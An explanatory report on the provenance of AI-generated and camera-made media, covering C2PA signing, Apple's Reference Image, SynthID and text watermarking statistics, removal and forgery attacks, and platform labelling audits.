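The level of risk depends heavily on who controls the machine that signs. Young and colleagues compare the main possibilities, starting with a data centre, where an image generator can create a picture and sign it in the same protected environment. The service has many layers of security, but they consider the most important to be administrators who are motivated to run it properly and can be trusted to do so. They argue that when Microsoft's own systems both generate and sign an image online, Microsoft can affirm that the record's statements are accurate as well as unaltered. The reader still has to trust Microsoft, whose researchers wrote the comparison.

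On a PC, the person with the strongest reason to falsify a record may also be the administrator. Most operating systems let the owner replace or modify any program, including the one that builds the record. Security hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key out of the machine, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program on that machine from using the key to sign a false record.

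Software makers would have to redesign most of their applications to close that gap. Young and colleagues suggest moving parts of a program into secure enclaves, protecting the path from the sensors, restricting which programs can request a signature, and refusing assertions typed by the user. Some of those measures would also rule out legitimate uses, such as a photographer typing a caption and signing it.

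Phones are easier to secure, and Young and colleagues call the problem "relatively tractable" on them. Android and iOS can detect whether somebody has *rooted* a phone, meaning removed the maker's restrictions on what its owner can change. They also run sensitive code where neither other apps nor the owner can interfere with it. A phone can then produce *device attestation*, a signed report that the expected software is running unmodified.

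Dedicated cameras vary more. Expensive models like those news organisations use may have security chips, but simple ones usually don't. Secure hardware protects the key and the signing program, but it would not by itself have prevented the Nikon incident, in which Horshack used an ordinary menu function that worked as Nikon had designed it.

Despite these weaknesses, there are good reasons to sign files outside a data centre. Someone who films police violence during an internet shutdown can't send the footage to a cloud service for signing. Young and colleagues want secure signing on local devices to be widely available for such cases, but they worry that unreliable records from PCs and cheap cameras will damage the reputation of reliable ones.

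Assurance levels could separate the two, since certificates already include them. Young and colleagues recommend that device makers obtain certificates that reflect how secure an offline device is, and that validators show the result in a way that discourages people from relying too heavily on weak records. When they wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how to display levels, and they expected platforms to make different choices. One might show the level while another hides low-level records.

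### Apple's approach

Apple's Reference Image changes both where the signing happens and whom the reader has to trust. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), the sensor signs its data, and the phone then sends the data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's privacy-protecting servers, which develop it into a picture that nobody can alter. The Photos app shows this reference image beside the ordinary photograph so that a viewer can look for edits.

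In Young and colleagues' terms, this protects the path from the sensor and moves the picture's development from a device its owner controls to a data centre. It should also stop an attack like Horshack's, because a file from a memory card would not carry the sensor's signature. However, viewers make the comparison with the ordinary photograph by eye, so they still have to decide whether a difference matters.

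The drawback is that Apple controls the system, which is separate from others. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, which examined beta software before the launch, reported that the feature does not use C2PA and that Apple would be able to revoke a sensor's past authentications. Nikon could have used that power, because it had to leave the last step to other people's validators. But it also makes a photographer's evidence depend on Apple's continued approval, with no outside certificate authority involved. Apple offers programming interfaces that let other developers' apps display reference images.

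The feature was also unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements (Apple, 2026). In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not capture reference images at launch, although people with current Apple software could view them.

### A trusted camera in front of a screen

None of these protections stops an attacker from photographing a monitor that shows an AI-generated image of a flood. This requires no camera fault, stolen key or rooted phone. The photo still satisfies Apple's promise, and the same trick works on other makers' signing cameras.

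Device attestation does not show whether a camera photographed a real scene or a screen. As C2PA describes it, a protected part of the device signs a hash of the record together with measurements of the application and the platform it runs on. The result shows whether somebody has modified the camera software. This is useful on a phone whose owner might have tampered with it, but an unmodified phone can still photograph a monitor.

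Depth data addresses the problem more directly. Some phones and cameras can measure the distance to many points in a scene, and a monitor appears as a nearby flat surface, whereas a real street recedes. An early version of C2PA's specification included a depth map among its standard assertions, so a camera could sign the distances along with the picture. A person or program still has to compare the two, and the device has to protect the depth readings as carefully as the pixels, or an attacker could supply false ones.

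Depth data is also less useful for some pictures. Genuine photographs of posters, walls and printed documents produce flat depth readings too. A flood seen from a distant hillside may be beyond the depth sensor's range, so the readings would neither confirm nor contradict it. A clear mismatch, such as a long street at a uniform distance of half a metre, is strong evidence that the camera photographed a screen. Missing depth data is weak evidence of anything, because many cameras can't record it.

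The time and place in the record offer another check, if the signature covers them. They show when and where the camera photographed the screen. If the signed position is an office in another town, or the signed time is a day before the rain began, the caption must be wrong. To pass this check, a forger has to photograph the screen in the right place at about the right time. That rules out many casual attempts, but it would not stop someone who took a laptop to Mill Road that morning.

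## Origin by watermark: whether a particular AI system made or altered the content

A forger who photographs an AI image on a monitor can get a valid camera signature, but the image may contain a watermark. The watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive in the photograph, although a screen and a lens distort pixels much more than a screenshot does. If a detector finds the mark, an AI system probably processed the picture, even though the camera's record doesn't show it. The reliability of this conclusion depends on the detector's error rate and on whether anyone else could have placed the same mark.

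### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. After the image generator finishes a picture, one neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark, and a second, the decoder, detects it. Google could have built the watermark into the generator, which in some designs does not reduce image quality, but it kept the two separate so that one detector could cover all its present and future models.

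Engineers train the encoder f and the decoder g together. Let x be an image, f(x) its marked copy, and τ a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as a crop, a small rotation or JPEG compression. Training adjusts both networks so that two results come out as often as possible:

- g(τ(f(x))) = +1, so the decoder recognises a marked image after the alteration
- g(τ(x)) = −1, so it ignores an unmarked image that went through the same alteration

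Training must also keep d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where d measures how different two pictures look and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark easier to detect but also more visible.

Automatic measures of visual difference are poor substitutes for human eyes, so Google also tests whether people can see the watermark. Team members look at an original and its marked copy side by side and try to pick out the marked one. The team aims for a success rate of about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Outside raters see one picture at a time and look for flaws. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures are the hardest to mark invisibly, and Google can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

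The watermark can also hold a short message, called the payload. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel image. The payload makes it possible for several generators or companies to use one watermarking system and still be told apart. This has mattered more since May 2026, when OpenAI began adding SynthID to its own images, because the presence of SynthID alone no longer identifies Google as the source.

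### From a score to a verdict

The decoder gives each image a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Many earlier systems worked this out from theory, for instance by treating each hidden bit in an unmarked image as a fair coin toss. Gowal and colleagues avoid this because real bits usually don't behave like fair coins. They compare the score with those of n unmarked images that they set aside for calibration:

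p = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose that 4 out of 9,999 calibration images score at least as high as the picture of Mill Road. Then p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that flags every image with a p of 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,000 unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues use that rate, 0.1%, to compare SynthID-O with its competitors.

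The guaranteed false positive rate holds only if the unmarked images people check resemble those in the calibration set. A museum that runs thousands of scanned drawings through a detector calibrated on photographs could see a quite different rate. If Google notices the problem, it can update the calibration set without retraining the networks.

Gowal and colleagues calculate a similar p-value against a set of marked images. The detector can then abstain when a score would not be unusual in either set.

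### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to go into the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A watermark replaces some of that randomness with numbers calculated from a secret key. The result reads as ordinary prose, but software with the key can find a pattern in it.

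Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues designed one of the simplest text watermarks in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the software uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and will contain 117 or more just under 1% of the time. A passage with 130 is very likely to have the watermark.

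The nudge distorts the model's probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who formerly worked at OpenAI, devised an alternative called Gumbel-max that leaves them unchanged on average over all keys. But the key completely determines each choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. SynthID's version for text, which Google uses in Gemini according to the think tank CEPA, picks tokens through a series of keyed contests, a method called tournament sampling.

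OpenAI's system, textGrain, is a compromise between green lists and Gumbel-max. According to OpenAI, at each step the software prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average out to the model's original ones. The key determines which set the model uses, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it. This keeps answers varied but weakens the signal.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the test that the system's technical report proposes. For each token the detector uses the key to calculate a number Y between 0 and 1. In unmarked text Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, because the writer knew nothing about the key. In marked text it tends to be high. The detector adds up

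T = −log(1 − Y₁) − log(1 − Y₂) − … − log(1 − Yₙ)

over all n tokens. A Y of 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to the total and a Y of 0.95 contributes about 3. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so T averages n, with a standard deviation of √n. More precisely, T follows what statisticians call a gamma distribution, and the detector takes its threshold from there.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234 for a passage of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and about 448 for one of 400 tokens. The shorter passage has to exceed its expected total by 17% and the longer one by only 12%, so longer marked passages are easier to detect. In OpenAI's tests on psychology passages, the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token passages and about 95% of marked 400-token passages, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

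Detection rates also vary by subject and language. Rijo reports substantially lower rates for mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. OpenAI tested all 24 official EU languages with translations of the same 500 prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. OpenAI can strengthen the mark for languages with low detection rates, and did so for those below 60%.

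### What a positive result attests

A positive detector result supports the claim that the item contains the pattern a certain provider's tools embed, according to a test that wrongly flags a stated share of unmarked items. Any further claim needs other evidence.

A positive result does not mean that the whole item is synthetic. Someone might upload a genuine photograph of the flood and ask an AI tool only to brighten the sky. OpenAI states that a signal alone does not show "whether, or to what extent" its tools generated or edited the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* makes the same point about writing. If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to proofread it, the corrected version can carry Claude's mark although the student did the thinking. Anthropic therefore treats a detected mark as a sign that Claude *may* have processed the text, while OpenAI uses the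 word "likely" for its own signals.

The mark does not identify a person either. OpenAI's signals contain no details about the user, the organisation or the prompt. They also do not show whether the content is accurate. An AI image of a flooded street captioned "Mill Road this morning" will give a positive result whether or not the road flooded.

### How often a positive is right

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 sounds as though a positive result must be 99.9% reliable. It isn't, because the rate describes how the detector treats unmarked items, and a person with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the item in front of them is marked. The answer also depends on how common marked items are among those that people check. If π is that share, t the share of marked items that the detector finds, and f the share of unmarked items that it flags, then

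probability that a positive is right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that an image detector finds 95% of marked images and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 others. If 5% of the images that people check are marked, then 100,000 images include 5,000 marked ones, and the detector finds 4,750 of them. It also flags 95 of the 95,000 unmarked images, so about 98% of its positives are right. If only 0.1% are marked, it finds 95 of the 100 marked images and flags about 100 of the rest, so about 49% of its positives are right.

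The same calculation gives worse results for text. The table adds a text detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures OpenAI published for 200-token psychology passages. The shares of marked items are again illustrative.

| Per 100,000 items checked | Marked items found | Unmarked items flagged | Positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector, 5% marked | 4,750 | 95 | 98% |
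| Image detector, 0.1% marked | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Text detector, 5% marked | 4,000 | 950 | 81% |
| Text detector, 0.1% marked | 80 | 999 | 7% |

Nobody knows what share of items is marked in most settings, and it can vary a great deal. By default, OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, while Anthropic marks the output of its supported Claude models worldwide. A positive result from OpenAI's text detector should therefore count for more on an essay from Dublin than on the same essay from Ohio, even at the same detection threshold.

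False positives are a much bigger problem for a platform that scans everything its users upload than for a picture editor who checks one suspicious photograph. Gowal and colleagues expect that platforms and search engines will eventually check most of what people share on the web. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 unmarked images, it would produce a million false flags in a billion.

Rerunning the same detector on the same file doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake. Separate evidence does help, such as a valid C2PA record that names the same provider. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, warn that agreement between signals is informative only when people understand how the signals depend on one another, because two apparently independent results can fail together. They also argue that the action should fit the evidence, so a detector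 score may be good enough to decide which images a person reviews first but far too weak for a public accusation.

### Checking tools and their disclaimers

OpenAI previewed a public checking page in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026). Visitors could upload images at first, and can now also upload audio files and PDFs. The page looks for a C2PA record from OpenAI and for a SynthID mark placed by OpenAI's tools. It doesn't look for other companies' marks, so an image from Gemini should produce no finding even though Google also uses SynthID. If the page finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion.

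The page's disclaimers are unusually thorough. OpenAI says in the help text that a detected signal doesn't confirm accuracy, ownership or context and can't rule out later editing, and that a watermark doesn't settle authorship or legal responsibility. Of the five properties considered here, OpenAI vouches for a limited form of origin and expressly disclaims truthfulness and integrity.

Text checks are not open to the public. OpenAI accepts applications to use its text detector from research and academic institutions and similar bodies, and reviews each one separately. Rijo reports that the company said it kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives. Anthropic limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, universities and news media, and to some business customers. Its public page, *Check if a file was made with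 Claude*, reads only the C2PA records in files.

Gowal and colleagues reported that Google's verification service for images was open to "trusted testers" in October 2025. By August 2026, California law required large AI providers to offer detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* covered thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found in testing that the tools need work.

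Microsoft Office has a harder task, because several people and an AI system may all edit one document over weeks. Microsoft (2026) describes three marks that work together:

- *C2PA record.* Files that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, creates in Word, Excel or PowerPoint can carry a signed record. The record may not survive editing, because the current standard doesn't yet support Office's editing and co-authoring.
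- *Office provenance marker.* Office stores an identifying number inside the file, where it stays through later editing in Microsoft 365 apps.
- *Text watermark.* The underlying AI model marks the text as it writes, and only the model provider's own detector can find that mark.

The Office marker is the most durable of these marks, but it proves the least. Microsoft notes that the marker doesn't mean AI produced all the content or necessarily wrote any particular part. A 40-page report could therefore contain the same marker whether Copilot tidied one paragraph or wrote the whole thing. Microsoft doesn't describe the marker as signed, so unlike a C2PA record, it offers no cryptographic evidence of who added it.

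### Removal and forgery

An attacker can try to remove a mark, so that AI content goes undetected, or forge one, so that content appears to come from a system that never processed it. Removal leads to a negative result, which is already weak evidence that the system was not involved. Forgery is the greater threat because it makes a positive result less reliable as evidence that the system made or altered the content.

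Text watermarks are often easy to remove, and this can happen without any intention to deceive. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after 25% of the words changed. The way these systems use context probably explains much of the drop. Most text watermarks calculate the pattern for each token from the tokens before it, according to *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), so changing a word also disrupts the pattern in the words that follow. Suppose the pattern at each position depends on the previous four tokens. If one token in four changes at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of positions keep an intact pattern.

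The detector needs far more text to make up for such losses, because the signal in T grows in proportion to the number of tokens that still carry the mark, while the random noise grows with √n. If editing halves the share of intact tokens, a passage must be about four times as long for the mark to be equally detectable.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculate when no test can detect a watermark. They assume that as a text's length n grows, the share of tokens that keep the mark is n⁻ᵖ and the model's uncertainty about each next token shrinks like n⁻ᑫ. With a fixed number of adjusted probability sets, software can detect textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2, whereas Gumbel-max is detectable if 2p + q is below 1. The two limits coincide when q is 0, so OpenAI's more varied answers reduce detectability only where the wording is predictable.

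CREATe, a university research centre, reports that a developer has released a tool that he claims strips the watermark from Claude's text. He said his motive was dislike of how Claude applies the mark, not fraud.

Images keep their watermarks better in ordinary use but not against determined attackers. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence. The winner of a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference stripped a variety of watermarks while keeping image quality high, and other researchers have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. The paper also cites practical attacks that transplant a watermark from one image to another, though these targeted open-source watermarking tools, not SynthID.

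Gowal and colleagues take forgery seriously because somebody could use it to pin an incriminating picture on a company or person. A forged mark could also make a genuine photograph of the flood look synthetic, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. Google trains SynthID so that the mark depends on the picture, which makes a mark copied to another picture less likely to work. A company can also store fingerprints of the images it generates and require a picture to match one of them as well as carry the right payload. The storage needed and the number of accidental matches both grow with the database, so the company may have to delete old fingerprints and lose this extra check on older images.

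The published false-positive rate measures accidental detections on ordinary unmarked images, so it does not count forgeries, which forgers choose because they will trigger the detector. In the example above, where 0.1% of 100,000 images are marked, if forgers add 100 images that all test positive, the share of positives that are correct drops from about 49% to about 32%, while the published error rate stays at 1 in 1,000.

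### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, which Young and colleagues cite on the weakness of text watermarks, argues that these failures are unavoidable. It defines a *strong* watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without seriously damaging the content. It then shows that no such watermark can exist under two premises about the attacker:

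1. *Judging quality.* The attacker can tell whether a given output is still a good response to the prompt.
2. *Making changes.* The attacker can alter an output in small ways that often preserve its quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to practically any other good response.

Under these premises, an attacker who makes enough changes effectively ends up with a random good response that no longer depends on the provider's key. A detector with a low false-positive rate rarely flags content that doesn't depend on the key, so it will almost certainly miss this response. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

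The premise about quality seems safer every year, since an attacker can use another AI model to judge quality. The premise about changes is easier to doubt. A legal clause or a mathematical proof may have few equally good versions, and small changes may ruin it before they produce another one. But such texts are also the hardest to watermark, because a text watermark needs a model that could have worded the answer in many ways, and the attack relies on the same flexibility.

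Some researchers have responded by attaching the mark to the meaning of a passage instead of its individual words. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) explains that the number of edits needed to defeat a word-based mark in varied text grows with the text's length, but an attacker can make enough edits by rewording the text while keeping its meaning. Marks based on meaning should resist rewording better, but the 2023 argument would still apply to them, as to any watermark, if its premises hold.

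Cryptographers have also proved a result in the other direction, that removing a certain text watermark must reduce the text's quality. Their proof assumes that the attacker knows less about good writing than the marked model does. They need this assumption because an attacker who could train an equally good model would have no reason to use the marked one. In their experiments with two small models, the strongest attack lowered the detection rate to 50% only by reducing the quality score to 0 out of 100. The two proofs are compatible because they assume attackers with different abilities. The assumptions of the pessimistic proof seem closer to the truth for a skilled attacker with access to a good unmarked model.

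In reply, Gowal and colleagues at Google accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. That is reasonable for a watermark that mostly has to work when nobody tries to remove it, as when someone pastes a generated picture into a blog post. It is not enough for a court or a newsroom that has to consider a motivated forger.

### Why a public detector helps attackers

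An attacker who can query a detector can alter a picture, check whether the detector still finds the mark, and try again if it does. Forgers can use the same method to alter an unmarked picture until the detector finds a mark. Young and colleagues call such attempts "oracle attacks" and recommend additional safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. Limiting the number of queries also helps. Publishing the detector's code and parameters is riskier than allowing queries, because attackers can then study it on their own machines without limit.

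A public C2PA validator doesn't help a forger in this way, because it doesn't contain the private key. Most watermark detectors, however, use the same secret that placed the mark. Cryptographers have built a text watermark whose detector needs no secret, by hiding a digital signature in the model's choice of words. Anyone can run the detector, and the designers prove that nobody can forge the mark without the private key. But an attacker can still use the detector to test edits until the mark disappears.

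When a detector is kept private, outsiders can't check its results. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the European Union had passed its marking law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. If a university accuses a student based on a private detector, the student can't repeat the test and has to trust whoever ran it. By contrast, anybody can repeat a C2PA check on a file they hold.

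### Models that anyone can download

A company can mark everything its servers produce, because customers have no access to the software that adds the mark. This doesn't work for *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because users can leave out the marking step on their own computers. For example, Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, comes with a built-in watermarker, which Nemecek and colleagues disabled when they generated 500 images for their experiments.

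Developers could try to build the mark into the model's parameters, so that users could not simply skip the watermarking step. Users could still retrain the model or choose one that never had a mark. No agreement among the large AI companies can change this for models people have already downloaded.

Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit in which only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. Someone who wants an unmarked picture of a flood on Mill Road can therefore avoid having to remove a watermark by choosing a generator that never adds one.

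## Missing and conflicting marks

Most files that people check today have no readable mark, and Young and colleagues expect this to continue until C2PA is more widespread. A reader who finds no AI mark in the picture of Mill Road may still decide that a camera must have taken it, and another who finds no camera credential may decide that it is probably fake. Whether either conclusion is reasonable depends on how often marks go missing for ordinary reasons.

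### Why marks go missing

Some files never had a mark. People who run open-weight models can skip the marking step, and many pictures were made before marking began. According to EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, TikTok lists the age of content among the reasons its detector may miss AI material made with TikTok's own tools. Most genuine photographs also lack a signed record, because few phones and cameras can make one. Epstein, a forensics specialist and former police detective, notes in *C2PA and media authentication* that phone owners also have to turn the feature on before they take a picture, which is hard in an emergency. Google's Pixel 10 is an exception because its camera app signs every JPEG.

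Other files lose their marks when people copy, edit or share them. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists re-encoding and most uploads as causes. Epstein explains that every program that edits or forwards a file in effect makes a new one, so a single program that doesn't follow the standard breaks the chain of records.

A mark can also be present but go unnoticed. Images from Meta AI contain an IPTC metadata field that identifies them as AI-generated. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they don't examine that field. Watermarks can also go unnoticed when the public has no tool to detect them. Of the thirteen AI providers that Indicator tested in August 2026, seven appeared to have no public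 detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own company.

### What platforms keep and show

The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a signed record to eight major social platforms. The AI Incident Database reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

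Later audits found some improvement. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. The results depended on the tool that made the item, the device that uploaded it and the platform.

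In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools make only one kind, so this produced 17 files, 15 of which had machine-readable marks. On 21 September the team uploaded the files from an empty account to four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

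| Share of AI uploads labelled | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the audits used different AI tools and the September numbers are small. Some of the September failures are hard to explain by missing marks. TikTok reads C2PA records, yet it labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI's tools, although both had C2PA records. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini.

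Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts, where the platform allowed it, to see which marks had survived. Most were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can find. These probably survived because the tools detect the SynthID watermark, which is in the pixels. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded file. Someone who saves a labelled video from another platform and posts it elsewhere will usually share a copy without that record.

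### What a missing AI mark proves

Suppose that 20% of the images a newsroom receives are AI-made and that the newsroom can find a mark in a quarter of those. Out of 100 images, 20 are AI-made, and the newsroom finds marks in 5 of them. The other 15 are among the 95 images with no detected mark, so finding no mark lowers the probability that an image is AI-made only from 20% to 15/95, or about 16%.

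In general, if π is the share of images that are AI-made and m is the share of those with a findable mark, then

probability that an unmarked image is AI-made = π(1 − m) / (1 − πm)

This leaves out false positives, which are too rare to matter here. With π still at 20%, raising m to 50% lowers the result to 11%, and raising it to 90% lowers it to 2%. A high m is difficult to achieve because several steps must all succeed. If 60% of AI images get a mark, half of those marks survive distribution, and detectors find five out of six of the surviving marks, m is only 25%. Jia and colleagues call the survival rate "durability" and argue that researchers should measure it along the routes media actually take, not on a fixed set of laboratory distortions.

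Platform labels give a similar result on real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined by hand 400 public posts found through searches for words such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 as deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass for genuine, and platforms had labelled 14 of these. About 11% of all the posts were therefore deepfakes, compared with about 8% of those without a label. The true figures are probably higher, because the team counted a post as AI-made only if it found clear signs.

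m also differs between groups of images. People who post generated pictures for fun have no reason to remove marks, while forgers will avoid or strip them. For an editor who suspects deliberate deception, m may be close to zero, in which case a missing mark is almost no evidence that the image is not AI-generated.

When there was good reason to expect a mark, its absence can be strong evidence that an image did not come from a particular generator. Suppose a rival accuses a photographer of making the Mill Road picture with a generator that marks everything it produces, and the photographer hands over the original file. An editor initially gives the accusation a 50% chance of being true. If the detector finds 95% of that generator's marks but finds none in this file, the probability falls to about 5%. The result does not help rule out other generators.

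### What a missing credential proves

Whether a missing camera credential makes a picture suspect depends on how many genuine photographs have one. Suppose again that 20 of 100 images are AI-made and that none of those 20 has a camera credential. If 2% of the genuine photographs have one, the chance that an image without a credential is AI-made rises from 20% to 20.3%, which is no reason for suspicion. If 90% have one, only 8 genuine photographs lack it, and the chance rises to 71%.

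As more people sign their photographs, distrusting an unsigned one looks more reasonable. Some uses of the marks require that distrust. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone can remove a record that identifies a file as AI-made, and that a checker could deter this only by treating a missing record as suspicious. Every genuine file would then need a record to avoid suspicion.

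Many genuine photographs without credentials would come from people with old or cheap phones, or from places where signing tools are not available, so they would not be a random sample. The 71% figure is wrong for those photographs. If nobody in a town owns a device that can sign, an unsigned photograph from there is no more suspicious than any other.

In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025), the human rights organisation WITNESS argued that a verifiable record is one sign of authenticity among several, along with fact-checking and forensic analysis, and that people should not automatically discredit content without one. Some people may have good reason not to sign their content. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), the details that make credentials useful can reveal who made a recording, and journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among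 those most at risk. Mahsa Alimardani, one of its speakers, said that systems for proving authenticity must not become tools of surveillance.

Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as credentials spread. They suggest that validation tools may then need to make clear that they cannot establish a file's provenance. They give footage of human rights abuses as an example where other evidence would be needed. The wording would matter because readers could easily take "cannot establish" to mean "probably fake".

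### A valid record on a watermarked image

Using a provenance record and a watermark together makes it less likely that content will end up with neither, but one does not independently confirm the other. When both identify an image as coming from Gemini, the same company's system added them, so if somebody misuses that system, the marks will agree and both will be misleading.

The marks can also conflict. Nemecek and colleagues call an image an "Integrity Clash" if it has a valid C2PA record that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. To create such images, they added Pixel Seal, a Meta watermark that hides 256 bits in the pixels, to their 500 unmarked Stable Diffusion XL pictures. They counted the watermark as detected if the decoder recovered at least 75% of the bits.

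Nemecek and colleagues signed each of 500 watermarked images twice, with two different records. The accurate record listed the action "created", named Stable Diffusion XL and gave the source type as a trained model. The misleading record listed the action "edited", named "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type. They say that the C2PA specification permits this omission because it does not require signers to disclose an AI origin. Both records passed the cryptographic check on every image, and the watermark detector recovered 99.9% of the watermark's bits on average.

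The researchers then gave the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool three versions of one image. For the version without a record, the tool reported no credential. It identified the version with the honest record as AI-generated, but displayed the one with the misleading record as human-edited and didn't mention AI. For both signed versions, its only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. A certificate from an authority on the trust list would remove that warning.

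The misleading record and the watermark can both be accurate. If somebody generates an image and then crops it in a photo editor, both "edited in a photo editor" and "generated by AI" are true. The conflict arises when a reader assumes, or a tool's display implies, that no AI was involved because the record lacks an AI assertion. An editor that follows the standard keeps an earlier record as an ingredient, so the generator's record would also have to be missing, as it would be if somebody edited a screenshot of the image.

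Nemecek and colleagues propose that software look for a valid record, an AI assertion in that record and a watermark, then compare the results. An image with a valid record and a watermark but no AI assertion would count as an "authenticated fake". To test whether the watermark would survive editing before the image was signed, the team also compressed or cropped watermarked images, or simulated screenshots of them, and then signed them with the misleading record. In every case the detector still recovered at least 90% of the watermark's bits, and the check classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

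The perfect score mostly reflects the strength of the watermark, since the rest of the check is a fixed set of rules. A weaker watermark might not survive the editing, leaving only the misleading record. The test also left out the most common legitimate case, a genuine signed photograph with no watermark. Its 500 unmarked images were AI-generated, and although the detector flagged none of them, that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about 0.6%. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one watermarking method, used only images, and did not test platforms' own moderation systems.

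According to the paper proposing this check, the obstacle to adoption is organisational, not technical, because different communities built the two kinds of mark. That seems right for a company that controls both a validator and a watermark detector. But an independent validator would need access to a detector for every watermark it might encounter, and most companies keep their detectors private or limit who can use them.

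### Linking the marks to one another

If a platform strips a file's provenance record, a watermark that serves as a soft binding can recover it. A validator reads the identifier in the watermark, fetches the generator's stored copy of the record, and compares the hash in that copy with the hash of the file. This comparison also protects against forgery, because a watermark copied from one picture to another will lead to a real record whose hash doesn't match the new picture.

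Recovery works fully only if nothing but the record has changed. If a platform has recompressed the picture, the hash no longer matches, and the validator can show that the picture resembles something the generator signed but not what happened to it afterwards.

Young and colleagues worked out every result that this kind of system could give. They assumed that an online service generates the content in a secure data centre, signs it, and adds a watermark and a fingerprint that both lead to the stored record. The record can match the file, fail to match or be missing, for example, and the watermark may be undetectable or lead to a record that the database has lost. Allowing for known attacks and errors, they listed 60 possible combinations of these results, which fall into five groups.

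| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attached record is valid and matches the file | 16 | High |
| The attached record is missing or fails, but the watermark leads to a stored record that matches | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored record that does not match the file | 10 | Low |
| Only the fingerprint finds a match | 18 | Lowest |
| None of the checks gives a usable result | 12 | Provenance cannot be asserted |

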